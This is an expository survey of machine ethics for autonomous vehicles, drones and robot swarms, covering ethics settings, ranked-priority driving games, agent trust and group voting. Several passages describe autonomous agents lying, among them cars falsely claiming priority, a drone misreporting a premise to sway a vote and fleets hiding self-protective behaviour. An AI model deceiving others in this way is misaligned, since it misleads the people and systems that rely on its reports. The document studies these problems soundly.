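So far both cars have had the same priorities. Their priorities may differ if owners can choose the *ethics setting*, the part of a vehicle's program that determines how it weighs harm to its occupants against harm to others. Suppose owners can set a car to be either impartial, so that it minimises total harm, or self-protective, so that it puts its occupants first.

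To see how the choices interact, take some invented risks, in deaths per 100 million trips. An impartial car's decisions expose its own occupants to a risk of 1 and the people in the other car to a risk of 1. A self-protective car's decisions cut the risk to its own occupants to 0.5 but raise the risk to the others to 3. The total for each owner is the sum of what the two cars contribute:

| | B chooses impartial | B chooses self-protective |
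|---|---|---|
| A chooses impartial | A: 2, B: 2 | A: 4, B: 1.5 |
| A chooses self-protective | A: 1.5, B: 4 | A: 3.5, B: 3.5 |

Whatever B does, A's risk is 0.5 lower with the self-protective setting, and the same is true for B. If both care only about their own safety, both choose that setting and face a risk of 3.5 each, although each would face a risk of only 2 if both chose the impartial setting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Communication helps much less here than in the lorry case, because A's best choice is the same whatever B announces. The difficulty comes from the owners' aims. If each wanted to minimise the total risk to both cars, both would choose the impartial setting, because it reduces the total from 5.5 to 4 when the other car is impartial and from 7 to 5.5 when the other car is self-protective.

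In *Autonomous Cars* (2017), Gogoll and Müller argued for a mandatory ethics setting because they expected that letting individuals choose would most likely produce a prisoner's dilemma. They held that a common setting designed to minimise harm would benefit society as a whole. Even an owner who cares only about personal safety has a reason to accept a rule that binds everybody, because it lowers that owner's risk from 3.5 to 2.

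Self-interest does not give everyone a reason to support the mandate. The owner of a heavy vehicle might face a risk of only 1.8 when all cars are self-protective, and would be worse off under a rule that brought everyone to 2. Pedestrians and cyclists have no setting to give up in exchange, so a bargain among car owners could ignore them. A supporter of the mandate can answer that car owners also walk, or that the rule is fair even to those who lose by it. The second answer is good, but it relies on fairness rather than each owner's interest.

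The dilemma also gives self-interested owners reason to accept rules other than the impartial setting. Suppose a rule allowed cars to favor their occupants mildly, with each car adding 0.8 to the risk inside it and 1.5 to the risk outside. If everyone followed it, each person's risk would be 2.3. That is worse than 2 but much better than 3.5, so owners would have reason to accept this rule if it were the only one on offer. Choosing between mandatory rules takes a further moral argument about whose risk should count and how much.

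Another objection is that a mandate overrides the owner's conscience. This objection is weak when the owner wants a self-protective setting, because that setting imposes risk on people who never agreed to it. It is stronger when the owner wants to accept extra personal risk to protect a child on the pavement. A regulator could meet the objection by requiring a minimum level of concern for others and letting owners exceed it, although an owner who did so would also be choosing for any passengers.

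Mandating impartial cars might also put people off buying automated cars. This is a practical worry because in surveys people approve of self-sacrificing cars but would rather not own one. Suppose each human-driven car contributes a total risk of 6, compared with 3.5 for a self-protective automated car and 2 for an impartial one. If 80% of drivers would buy the self-protective car, the average risk per car is 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 4. If only 50% would buy the impartial car, the average is the same, 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. With these numbers, the mandate lowers the average risk only if more than half of drivers still buy an automated car.

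Regulators could instead leave the choice to owners and use an insurance charge to discourage self-protection. Switching to self-protection lowers A's risk by 0.5 units and raises B's by 2. The charge would reverse A's choice if A would rather accept 0.5 units more risk than pay it. Both policies need inspection, because when the other owners comply, each owner can still reduce their own risk by 0.5 units by secretly altering the car's software.

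### Games between cars with ranked priorities

A setting with two positions simplifies the problem, because cars from different companies may each follow a whole rulebook. Engineers predict how such cars will act together by treating the situation as a game in which each player compares outcomes by its own ranking.

*How Bad is Selfish Driving* (Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues, 2022) studies urban driving games. Each car's first priority is to avoid a collision. It chooses among collision-free paths based on its distance from other vehicles and personal objectives such as comfort and travel time. Earlier work expressed these priorities with a lexicographic order.

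Ranking safety above time does not determine which vehicle goes first. Suppose a car and a loaded lorry reach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. Waiting would delay the car by 2 seconds and the lorry, which accelerates slowly, by 10. If the car waits, the outcome is an equilibrium because the car cannot go earlier without a collision and the lorry has no reason to wait. If the lorry waits, the outcome is also an equilibrium, for the same reason with the roles reversed. The total delay is then five times as long, even though both vehicles rank safety above time and neither breaks a rule.

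Some games have no such resting point. For example, an escort car's top priority may be to share a lane with a van, while the van's top priority is to have a lane to itself. On a two-lane road, each lane change that satisfies one vehicle gives the other a reason to move. Many urban driving games avoid this cycle because they are potential games, in which a single quantity falls whenever one player improves its own result. If the cars choose from a finite set of paths, these improvements cannot continue forever, so cars that take turns improving their plans eventually reach an equilibrium.

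Posetal games, which several of the same researchers introduced in 2022, are named after partially ordered sets, or posets, and allow partial rankings, as rulebooks do. An outcome is an equilibrium if no car can get a result it definitely prefers by changing only its own path. For example, one path might score 0 for disturbing residents and 2 for using a bus lane, while another scores 1 and 0, where lower is better. If the designers have not ranked the two rules, the car prefers neither path, and both may belong to equilibria. If they rank the residents first, only the first path can. The work on posetal games gives sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to exist when cars choose from finite sets of paths. It also shows that ranking more of the rules can narrow the set of equilibria, which leaves fewer outcomes for the cars to disagree about.

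### Solving ranked games quickly enough to drive

Steering and braking are continuous, and a game in which cars rank their priorities is hard to solve over continuous movements. Each car can pursue a priority only among the options that are best for the priorities above it, and those options also depend on what every other car does. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (de las Heras Molins, Roy-Almonacid and colleagues, 2025) breaks this problem into smaller ones with a method called lexicographic iterated best response over time.

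The program plans a short distance ahead. It starts with the plans it computed for the cars last time, shifted forward and extended to fill the new period. It then takes one car, holds the others' plans fixed, and revises that car's plan by working down its ranking one priority level at a time. It repeats this for each car in turn, using the updated plans, until the plans barely change or it reaches a fixed number of rounds. The cars carry out the first few steps, and the program measures their new positions and plans again.

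In one simulation, an ambulance tried to pass two cars travelling in opposite directions. The simulation was run twice with the same positions, road and physical limits, but with a different ranking of the cars' priorities each time. With the ranking for a motorway, where there were no pedestrians, one car veered slightly out of its lane and the other briefly left the road to avoid a possible collision. With the ranking for a town, the first car kept to the edge of its lane, and the second turned sharply towards the middle of the road to stay clear of pedestrians. The ambulance overtook in the opposite lane.

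To measure speed, de las Heras Molins and colleagues ran 20 variations of a simpler case in which all the vehicles travelled in the same direction. Adding a third level of priority slowed the existing method sharply but hardly affected the new one. The existing method's average time to solve each planning problem rose from 44.51 seconds with two levels to 2,676 seconds, about 45 minutes, with three. A single round of the new method took 0.36 seconds with two levels and 0.32 seconds with three.

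The evidence on accuracy is thinner. The researchers compared each plan with the one a further round would produce, so a small difference means the plans had settled, but not necessarily that they were good. They cite a theorem that iterated best response converges to an equilibrium under certain assumptions, which they say these games meet. However, some of their own test runs had not settled even when the limit was 1,000 rounds. A run that stops at the limit may produce a plan that is not an equilibrium.

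Even when the method settles, the result can be poor. At the broken-down lorry, suppose the last computed plan has both cars keeping right. Each car's best response is to keep right, so the method stops at once with a result of 6 and never finds the result of 10. On the one-lane road, the order of computation matters. If both drivers are about to continue and the program updates them at the same time, both switch to swerving, then both switch back, and so on. If it updates them in turn, the first swerves and the second continues. De las Heras Molins and colleagues mention computing the responses in parallel to save time, but this could prevent agreement in a case like this one.

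### How inefficient selfish driving can be

A group of self-interested cars may settle on any of several equilibria. Zanardi and colleagues measure how bad the worst one could be with the *price of anarchy*, which is the total cost to all cars in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that any combination of paths could achieve. A value of 1 means that the cars' self-interest adds nothing to the total cost.

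In this model, each car occupies a series of small patches of road at particular times, along with wider zones around it. The penalty for using a patch rises with the number of cars that use it. If the penalty is proportional to that number, the price of anarchy is at most 2.5. The bound is about 9.6 if the penalty rises with the square of the number, and about 41.5 if it rises with the cube. Cars whose penalties rise more steeply with crowding can therefore, in principle, get stuck in much worse patterns.

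To derive the value of 2.5, let *E* be the total cost in some equilibrium and *O* the lowest possible total. In equilibrium, no car gains by switching alone to its path in the best plan, so *E* is at most the sum of the costs each car would incur if it alone switched. With proportional costs, that sum is at most (5/3)*O* + (1/3)*E*, so *E* ≤ (5/3)*O* + (1/3)*E*, which rearranges to *E* ≤ 2.5*O*.

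Personal costs, such as fuel and harsh acceleration, lower the bound because other cars do not affect them. Suppose every car's personal cost is at least *α* times its crowding cost, both in the equilibria and in the best plans. With proportional crowding costs, the bound simplifies to (5 + 3*α*)/(2 + 3*α*). It is 2.5 when *α* is 0, 1.6 when *α* is 1 and about 1.3 when *α* is 3, and it approaches 1 as *α* grows.

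Zanardi and colleagues also trained simulated cars by trial and error. In some runs each car learned to serve its own interests, and in others a single controller learned to drive them all. They compared the worst selfish result with the best result they had found:

| | Two cars | Three cars | Four cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Merging | 1.41 | 1.16 | 1.27 |

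These ratios probably understate the true values, since each comes from only five to ten trained policies and a worse equilibrium may exist. The simulation also does not test the theorem directly, because the proof covers cars that commit to a whole path at the start, while the simulated cars kept responding to one another. Encouragingly, independent learning still came within 41% of the best known result in every case, with no central controller and no messages.

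The ratio has limits as an ethical measure. It adds up only the costs of the cars in the game, so a frightened pedestrian counts only if some car's cost includes the pedestrian. It also doesn't measure whether risk and delay are divided fairly, so a low total can include a long wait for one driver. The bound applies to costs that can be added together. It can fail under strict priorities, as it did for the car and the loaded lorry on the narrow road, where the worse equilibrium had five times the cost of the better one. The bound holds in the congestion model partly because a car incurs a cost for each patch of road even when it is alone there, which keeps the lowest possible total well above zero.

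Separate training runs also produced different "driving cultures", in which the cars gave way to one another in different orders. Each order worked among cars that had learned it together. If two companies trained their fleets separately, each fleet could be efficient on its own but have no shared convention for giving way when the two met at a junction.

### When another vehicle's priorities are unknown or false

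All these calculations require information about the other vehicles' priorities. De las Heras Molins and colleagues assume complete information, meaning that the program has every car's rules and their order. Suppose the ambulance in their simulation computed its path with the motorway ranking, but the oncoming car had the ranking for a town. The ambulance's program would predict that the car would leave the road to make room, but the car would turn towards the middle. The ambulance's plan would be the correct solution to a game in which the car had the motorway ranking. Replanning every few steps would correct the car's position in the calculation, but not its ranking, so the next prediction could be wrong in the same way.

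One way to fill the gap is to infer priorities from the law. Shu, Ning and colleagues (*Decision Making in Urban Traffic*, 2025) give each nearby road user a number between −1 and 1 based on who has the right of way. Pedestrians and cyclists on or near the road get 1, and a vehicle facing a red light gets −1. Vehicles with a weaker claim to go first or a weaker duty to yield get values between −0.25 and 0.25, depending on how close they are to the junction. Their program uses these numbers to predict behaviour and then looks for a Nash equilibrium. They tested it in simulation and on a full-size shuttle bus.

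Right of way is public, so two cars from different companies can work it out without revealing anything about their software. However, it specifies only what others should do, and a driver who runs a red light has the same right-of-way value (−1) as one who stops. It also doesn't cover many of the choices that an ethical ranking settles, such as whether a car would mount a verge rather than brake hard enough to injure a passenger. Zanardi and colleagues note that some planners instead track several possible equilibria and favour the one that other drivers seem to prefer. Observing behaviour helps less with rare choices than with common ones, because two cars with opposite rankings of passengers and cyclists may drive identically for years before meeting a situation in which the rankings lead to different actions.

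A cautious program could choose a path that is safe under every ranking the other car might plausibly have. The ambulance would wait until the oncoming car had moved. This avoids relying on a guess, but the delay may matter to the patient, and two cautious cars can end up waiting for each other.

Cars could also report their priorities to one another, but their owners would then have a reason to misreport them. Suppose cars at a narrow bridge give way to whichever reports the greater urgency. An owner who reports the maximum never waits longer and often waits less. If every owner does this, the reports no longer distinguish a trip to hospital from a trip to the shops. Receiving cars would do best to ignore them, much as Regan argued that agents may disregard messages they have no reason to believe. Emergency services can protect their signals with credentials that other vehicles can verify,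 but a private car carrying someone in labour has no such credential.

Some false reports benefit the sender because other vehicles believe them. If a car on the one-lane road announces that it will never swerve, an oncoming car that believes it has a strong reason to swerve, which spares the first car from having to. A manufacturer could gain by building that announcement into its whole fleet, even if its cars would swerve at the last moment. If a second manufacturer did the same and each fleet's planner relied on its own announcement working, two cars could approach each other, each expecting the other to yield, and discover the error too late for either to do so.

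## How agents judge one another and decide as a group

A vehicle that cannot rely on what other vehicles announce can still watch what they do. *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) describes a procedure that an agent can use to choose its own actions and to judge those of others. Its judgements can affect which agents it cooperates with. Cooperating agents also need a way to combine their opinions into one decision, and rules about who may take part.

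### How an agent judges its own options

The agent starts from its goals, called desires, and its beliefs about the situation. It works out which actions are possible and which would satisfy a desire, then applies its moral values and rules. Each value comes with a description of the actions that support it. For example, giving to a poor person supports generosity. A moral rule gives an action or a value a label, such as moral or immoral, in given circumstances.

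These labels may not be enough to choose an action, because the moral action may not be the desired one, or two moral rules may conflict. The agent therefore also has a set of ethical principles and an order of preference among them. Each principle takes what the agent knows about an action (whether it is possible, desired and moral) and returns yes or no.

Cointe and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from the philosopher Benjamin Constant. Agent A is hiding in B's house from C, who wants to kill A. C asks B where A is and threatens to kill B if B doesn't cooperate. B has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie, and wants to avoid trouble with C. One of B's principles is the doctrine of double effect, which permits an act with a bad effect only if, among other conditions, the bad effect is not the means to the good one and the reason for allowing it is serious enough.

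| B's options | Satisfies double effect | Breaks no moral rule | Is possible and supported by a moral rule or desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lie | No | No | Yes |
| Refuse to answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

B ranks the principles from left to right and compares the options lexicographically. Lying fails the top principle. Telling the truth and refusing tie on that principle, but refusing does better on the next one. If B used only the top principle, it would face a dilemma between two equally rightful actions.

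The example shows how the ordering works, but the researchers supplied the entries in the table, and some are debatable. Telling a killer where to find the victim may not satisfy the doctrine of double effect. The model also has no degrees of desire or rightness, so B cannot weigh the chance that C will carry out the threat.

### How an agent judges others

To judge another agent, the program runs the same procedure and checks whether the action it observed is among the rightful ones. The judgement depends on how much information the program has about the other agent. In a blind judgement, it has only the observed action and uses its own beliefs, values and principles for everything else.

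Cointe and colleagues programmed a small demonstration with characters from the Robin Hood legend. Robin believes that Paul is the only poor person, so his program selects giving money to Paul. Little John gives money to Peter instead, and Robin's blind judgement is that the gift is unethical. When the researchers replaced Robin's beliefs with Little John's, that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, Robin judged the same gift ethical.

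The drones searching the town after the earthquake could make the same mistake. If a drone missed the fire crew's message that the school was empty, it would judge its neighbours unethical for turning away from the school after they received the message.

An agent may also know another agent's moral rules, which lets it take account of special duties, much as people judge a doctor by a medical code. If it knows everything that goes into the other agent's decision, it can reproduce the whole process. This tests whether the other agent follows its own ethics, but not whether those ethics are good. For example, a drone programmed to ignore poor districts would pass the test if it consistently ignored them.

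The blind test is also strict. Giving to Paul was Robin's only rightful action, so he would have judged Little John unethical for doing nothing or for giving to anyone else. A drone that searched the second-best street would get the same verdict as one that abandoned a survivor.

### Building and withdrawing trust

A single bad verdict on another agent is weak evidence, especially when it may result from a missed message. *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018) combines many verdicts into an "ethical image" of the other agent, which is the weighted share of its observed actions that the judging agent considers rightful. The program converts this share into a label, such as "congruent" for 0.75 or more, and a trust rule determines whether the label is good enough for cooperation.

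Suppose a drone has watched a neighbour take ten actions, and judged the first eight rightful and the last two wrong. With equal weights, the share of rightful actions is 8/10 = 0.8, so the drone trusts its neighbour. If the two most recent actions count three times as much, the share falls to 8/(8 + 6) = 0.57 and the drone withdraws its trust. If the neighbour had instead made its two mistakes at the start, the same weights would raise its share to 12/14 = 0.86. Boissier and colleagues describe giving recent actions more weight as a form of forgiveness. Weights can also reflect consequences, so that nine routine manoeuvres don't make up for one abandoned survivor.

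Trust can be limited to certain rules, so an agent might trust another to be honest but not to be careful. An agent's own moral rules can also refer to trust, for example by defining a responsible agent as one that delegates tasks only to agents it trusts. Under that rule, a drone with a low battery would hand over a survivor only to a trusted neighbour. If the only drone in range was one it distrusted, following the rule would leave the survivor without a drone, so designers also need to account for the harm of refusing to cooperate.

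*Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* illustrates the approach with a simulated asset market, where trading programs can have environmental values and can see a record of one another's orders. Drones would have less information about one another, because they often lose sight of each other and cannot tell from a flight path what a neighbour's sensors detected.

### The ETHICAA classification of conflicts

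These models come from ETHICAA, the French project on ethical conflicts. The division into logical, knowledge and resource conflicts, which applied to the drones in the search, is older and comes from Pizziol. Boissier and colleagues adopted it for the project's 2015 roadmap. The division covers conflicts of any kind, including ones with no moral content.

The roadmap describes ethical conflicts by whether the agents are software or robots, whether they decide individually or collectively, whether they share information or act physically, and whether lives may be at stake. It treats unmanned vehicles mainly as individual decision-makers whose actions can endanger people, and online communities as collective decision-makers that share information. A group of search drones decides collectively, like an online community, but can physically endanger people, like an unmanned vehicle.

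The roadmap also describes conflicts between individual and common welfare. In one example, personal assistant programs arrange a meeting for three users. The first user is unavailable for a reason that their assistant may reveal to the second user but not to the third. The group needs a consensus, the first user needs privacy, and it is unclear whether the assistant may lie.

When one agent judges another unethical, the disagreement can have three sources, according to Boissier and colleagues in the 2018 report. The verdict alone does not identify which one is responsible, although each calls for a different remedy:

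| What differs | Example in the search | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| View of the situation | Only one drone has heard that the school is empty | Relaying the message |
| Values and moral rules | Only one drone's rules forbid filming inside homes | A common rule agreed by the owners |
| Ethical principles and their order | Both drones count leaving a survivor as wrong, but only one may do it to reach more people | A common ranking agreed by the owners |

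A group can also have a *collective ethics*, a set of moral rules and principles that guides its joint actions. The group's designers might write these rules down, as when a team of emergency robots adopts a medical code, or the rules might emerge from the members' behaviour. They can conflict with a member's own ethics. In the project's example, Friar Tuck considers all stealing immoral but wants to join Robin Hood's band, which steals from the rich and gives to the poor. He could make an exception to his rule, set his own ethics aside while he is a member, or take part only in the giving. The project raises such cases as open questions.

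### Caesar

A group decision can also go wrong because a member accepts a request it should have refused. In *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*, Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues (2022) propose Caesar, a framework that sets out what each agent should check. The participants can be robots, vehicles or people. Each has a role, such as leader, peer, subordinate or proxy, and may have a rank, such as doctor or nurse.

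Suppose someone in a care home asks a robot to increase a patient's medicine. The robot goes through three checks:

1. It compares the request with its built-in norms, and refuses if it knows that the dose would cause harm.
2. It compares the request with its security, safety and privacy settings. A dose within the permitted limits could still be wrong for this patient, so the robot checks whether the sender has clearance to change it.
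3. It calculates how far it trusts the sender, using the sender's position, their past dealings and the results of the other checks.

The robot then accepts the request, refuses it or excludes the sender from the decision. It does not always refuse a request that breaches the settings. For example, if no senior doctor is available and a patient will die without a procedure, the robot may consider temporarily breaching the settings so that a nurse can perform it. Caesar specifies which information should go into this decision, but not how to make the trade-off or how agents with conflicting ethical views should reach agreement.

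The system can log each layer's output for accountability. An investigator could then discover that a robot let a stranger into a room because somebody had tricked it into lowering its security settings. Frasheri and colleagues also recommend digital signatures, so that a sender cannot deny having made a request. These records take up storage and reduce the participants' privacy, and somebody still has to decide who is responsible for the outcome.

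The care home example is worked out on paper. Frasheri and colleagues also simulated five cars using a junction where the traffic light turned green for any car that announced it had priority. They ran 800 simulations of each of four cases, covering every combination of whether there was a genuine priority vehicle and whether one car lied. On average, the lying car reached its destination sooner and delayed the others, including the genuine priority vehicle.

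However, the simulated cars did not calculate trust and had no security or safety settings. The experiment therefore measured the damage a lie can do but did not test whether Caesar would prevent it. Frasheri and colleagues suggest that cars could record one another's announcements and look for discrepancies. This might catch a car that lies occasionally, but not one that claims to be an ambulance at every junction, because its announcements would be consistent.

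### Why voting is not enough

Even honest agents with the same values can have trouble deciding together. Suppose three drones hovering over rubble are deciding whether one of them should descend to lower a radio. All three accept that it should descend only if a person is below and the descent is safe.

| | A person is below | Descending is safe | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
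| Drone 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Drone 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each drone's answers are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. One drone descends if the group votes on the two premises and derives the conclusion, but they all stay up if the group votes directly on the conclusion. The designers have to choose a procedure in advance, and their choice affects how often the group makes each kind of mistake.

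To compare the procedures, suppose each drone judges each premise correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of three then judges a premise correctly with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. If a person is below and descending is safe, voting on the premises leads to a descent with probability 0.896² = 0.80. When the drones vote on the conclusion, each votes to descend with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and a majority does so with probability 0.70. The same method gives the chance of an unsafe descent:

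| Procedure | Chance of descending when a person is below and it is safe | Chance of descending when a person is below and it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each premise | 80% | 9.3% |
| Majority vote on the conclusion | 70% | 6.9% |
| Majority on the person, unanimity on safety | 46% | 0.7% |

Voting on the premises produces more safe descents than voting on the conclusion, but also more unsafe ones. If safe and unsafe situations are equally common, voting on the premises does better unless an unsafe descent is more than four times as bad as a missed safe one. Requiring unanimity on safety prevents nearly all unsafe descents, but it also prevents more than half of the safe ones, and a single drone with a broken sensor can keep the group in the air indefinitely.

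Voting on the premises makes the result easier to explain, because the log contains a majority for each reason and a decision that follows from them. After a vote on the conclusion, an investigator might find that the group agreed a survivor was there and that it was safe to descend, but still voted against descending.

However, voting on the premises can reward a false report. Drone 2 believes that descending is unsafe, but the other two outvote it. If it falsely reports that nobody is below, the majority on that premise changes to "no" and the group stays up. Drone 2 gets the outcome it thinks is right, but the group now has false information about the survivor. In a vote on the conclusion, Drone 2 could vote against descending without lying.

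All the percentages above hold only if the drones' errors are independent. If the three drones have the same type of camera and smoke causes the same errors in all of them, a majority is no more accurate than one drone. Voting also discards information about the quality of the evidence. If drone 1 has a clear thermal image and drone 3 is looking through a wall, the drones would do better to share their readings than to count each opinion once.

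### Faulty and dishonest members

A majority gives even less protection when some members are dishonest. Boissier and colleagues noted in 2015 that reputation systems, in which agents share their experiences of one another, can deal with a single malicious agent but remain vulnerable to several working together. The danger is greater in an open swarm, where robots can join and leave during a task, because an attacker could add enough robots to win every vote.

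In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues proposed membership rules for such swarms. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that makes decisions through shared programs instead of a central authority. The robots keep a common record on a blockchain, which makes past entries hard to alter, and the voting rules run as a program on the blockchain.

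A removal begins when at least half the swarm, and at least five robots, propose one. Each eligible robot then submits a list of suspects. The program removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists and has at least five votes against it. The original members can vote from the start, but newcomers must first contribute a set number of valid readings.

The robots had to estimate what share of an arena's floor tiles were white. The correct answer was 25%. Some faulty robots always reported 0%. Others reported a little less than the swarm's average, which biased the result without making them stand out. Faulty robots that had gained a vote used it against honest ones. Zakir and colleagues compared a probation of one reading with a probation of ten, running each condition ten times in simulation.

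The hardest test began with 12 honest robots, and every newcomer was faulty. Newcomers arrived at intervals, and two more joined after each removal. With a probation of one reading, newcomers soon voted out honest robots, and the faulty share reached as much as 100%. With a probation of ten readings, the share still rose as high as 80%, but most of the faulty robots could not yet vote. It fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, after the researchers stopped adding faulty robots, so the experiment does not show that the swarm could withstand a continuing attack.

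When half the newcomers were honest, the longer probation let the swarm almost double in size by the end while it removed faulty members, but the swarm also expelled some honest robots. Because the white tiles were clustered, honest robots in different places got different readings and could look like outliers. The robots also treated near-identical readings as a sign of collusion, although honest robots' estimates become similar as the swarm approaches the right answer. In a search, expelling an honest drone could leave a street unwatched.

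Zakir and colleagues also tested four configurations with real robots, running each once. Each run started with eight robots in a one-square-metre arena. The swarm's size changed roughly as it had in the simulations. One run per configuration is too few to estimate how often the rules would fail.

The rules also give the founding robots a lot of power. They can vote immediately, and only they can add blocks to the shared record. When the swarm expelled too many of them, the record could stall, which stopped further removals. The robots cannot change the length of the probation or the size of the majority. Zakir and colleagues suggest that human stakeholders could vote on such rules while the robots handle routine removals.

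Moral disagreements would be harder to handle this way, because a drone's values can't be checked against a fact like the 25% of white tiles. Suppose four drones carry the fire service's program and one carries the ambulance service's. If the ambulance drone stays with a survivor while the others move on, they could vote it out as an outlier, even though it is working as its owner intended.

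## Dividing risk, delay and right of way among connected vehicles

When vehicles make a joint decision, they also determine who bears the resulting risk and delay. A car without a radio can shift risk onto others by the way it steers, but it can only predict how they will respond. Connected cars can arrange for one to brake while another swerves, so their planner can compare combinations of movements. The planner may have to choose which car faces the greater danger in an emergency, and it has to choose who waits at a busy junction.

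### Total risk and the worst individual risk

A van and a hatchback, each with one person inside, are sliding towards each other on an icy bend. Their shared planner finds two joint manoeuvres, with these chances of injury:

| | Van | Hatchback | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre A | 1% | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| Manoeuvre B | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

A planner that minimises total risk chooses A, and one that minimises the highest individual risk chooses B.

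The case for minimising the total is that fewer people get hurt. In 1,000 emergencies like this one, A would injure about 80 people and B about 100. People who didn't know which vehicle they would be in would also have reason to prefer A, because their average risk would be 4% rather than 5%. That argument is weaker when the roles are predictable, for example if small cars usually get the higher risk and their owners face the 7% repeatedly.

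The case for protecting the worst-off person is that a benefit to someone safer does not compensate the person in most danger. Under A, the hatchback's occupant faces a 7% risk so that the van's occupant can face 1%. The van's occupant could reply that switching to B raises their own risk by 4 points and lowers the hatchback occupant's by only 2. Supporters of B must therefore believe that reducing a high risk matters more than reducing a low one, even when the reduction is smaller.

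The worst-off rule becomes hard to defend as the number of vehicles grows. With ten vehicles, suppose A gives one a 7% risk of injury and each of the others 1%, while B gives all ten a 5% risk. The expected number of injuries is 0.16 under A and 0.5 under B, but the worst-off rule still selects B. A compromise is to minimize the expected number of injuries plus *w* times the highest individual risk, where someone has to choose the weight *w*. With two vehicles, this selects B once *w* is above 1, but with ten, *w* has to be above 17.

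Manoeuvre C would endanger a cyclist who has no transmitter and is safe under both A and B. It steers both vehicles towards the cycle lane, which puts a 1% risk on each occupant and a 4% risk on the cyclist. A planner that counted only connected vehicles would choose C even if the cyclist's risk were 40%. Counting the cyclist gives a total risk of 6% and a highest risk of 4%, so C is still the best choice under both rules. But if the planner also counts severity, and the cyclist's injuries would be three times as bad as an occupant's, the cyclist's score rises to 12 and the two rules favour A and B again. Even with the original numbers, the cyclist has a complaint that neither rule takes into account, because C moves a danger from the people already in it to somebody who was safe.

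### From crash ethics to planners that distribute risk

The debate about programming such choices began with single cars. In an early paper, *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) argued that even a perfectly functioning automated car will sometimes crash, that some of its decisions beforehand will have a moral component, and that there is no obvious way to encode human morals in software. Programmers decide how an automated car will behave in a crash months or years before it happens, whereas a human driver decides in the moment.

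In Goodall's example, a bus veers into an automated car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past on the right. That avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course, which is unlikely, and otherwise leads to a severe collision. A simple program would multiply the severity *s* of each possible outcome *x* by its probability given the chosen path *X*, and add the results:

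*f*(*X*) = Σ *s*(*x*) P(*x* | *X*)

With invented severities of 5 for the head-on crash and 9 for the failed squeeze, and a 20% chance that the bus corrects, squeezing past has an expected severity of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. This is higher than 5, so the car should hit the bus. Squeezing past is better only if the chance of correction exceeds about 44%. A connected bus could announce that it was correcting, which would largely remove the need to guess.

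Goodall did not think this formula was enough. A car that minimised damage would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, and the safer of two cars, so people who had paid for protection would become targets. Goodall proposed a remedy in three phases. Developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists would first agree on open rules, such as protecting vulnerable road users above all. Machine learning would later handle cases the rules did not cover, and finally the system would have to explain its decisions in ordinary language. Goodall also warned that a manufacturer could hide extra self-protection in a neural network, where only long-term crash trends would reveal it.

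Later planners apply risk calculations to all driving, including situations where no crash is imminent. Building on a cost function from Geisslinger (2021), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a program that generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on each path. Risk *R* is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate uses speed, mass, angle and point of impact, and leaves out age and gender. The program rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk unless no better one exists, so it would stay behind a cyclist if overtaking were too dangerous. It then scores the remaining paths for comfort, progress and risk. For *n* road users, the risk score combines four terms:

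| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | *J*<sub>B</sub> = (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ)/*n* | Reduce risk overall |
| Equality | *J*<sub>E</sub> = average of \|*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ\| over all pairs | Avoid large differences |
| Worst harm | *J*<sub>M</sub> = (highest *H*)<sup>γ</sup>, with γ ≥ 1 | Limit the worst possible injury |
| Responsibility | *J*<sub>R</sub> = Σ *r*ᵢ*R*ᵢ, with 0 ≤ *r*ᵢ < 1 | Count risk less for those who caused it |

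The score is *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>*J*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>*J*<sub>M</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>R</sub>, where each *w* is a weight. The published formula for *J*<sub>R</sub> does not divide by *n*. With three road users and an *r* of 0.5, endangering the responsible person would then improve the planner's score, so a working version needs to divide both terms by *n*.

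The worst-harm term ignores probability, so it is the same for a 7% risk and a 5% risk of the same injury. On the icy bend, the equality term leads the planner to choose B. If injuries are equally severe and the weights are equal, the first two terms give A a score of 4 + 6 = 10 and B a lower score of 5 + 0 = 5. But with the equality term, the planner would also prefer a manoeuvre that put a 7% risk on both vehicles (7 + 0 = 7) to A, although this would make the van's occupant worse off and help nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. A planner that minimised the highest risk, and broke ties by comparing the next highest, would avoid it.

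In 2,000 simulated scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner, with equal weights, with a selfish planner and one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car faced about as much risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, while people outside it, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less. The accidents mostly followed this pattern, but there were few of them, and the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to some of the people outside the car. The researchers left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car. They left the choice of weights to society.

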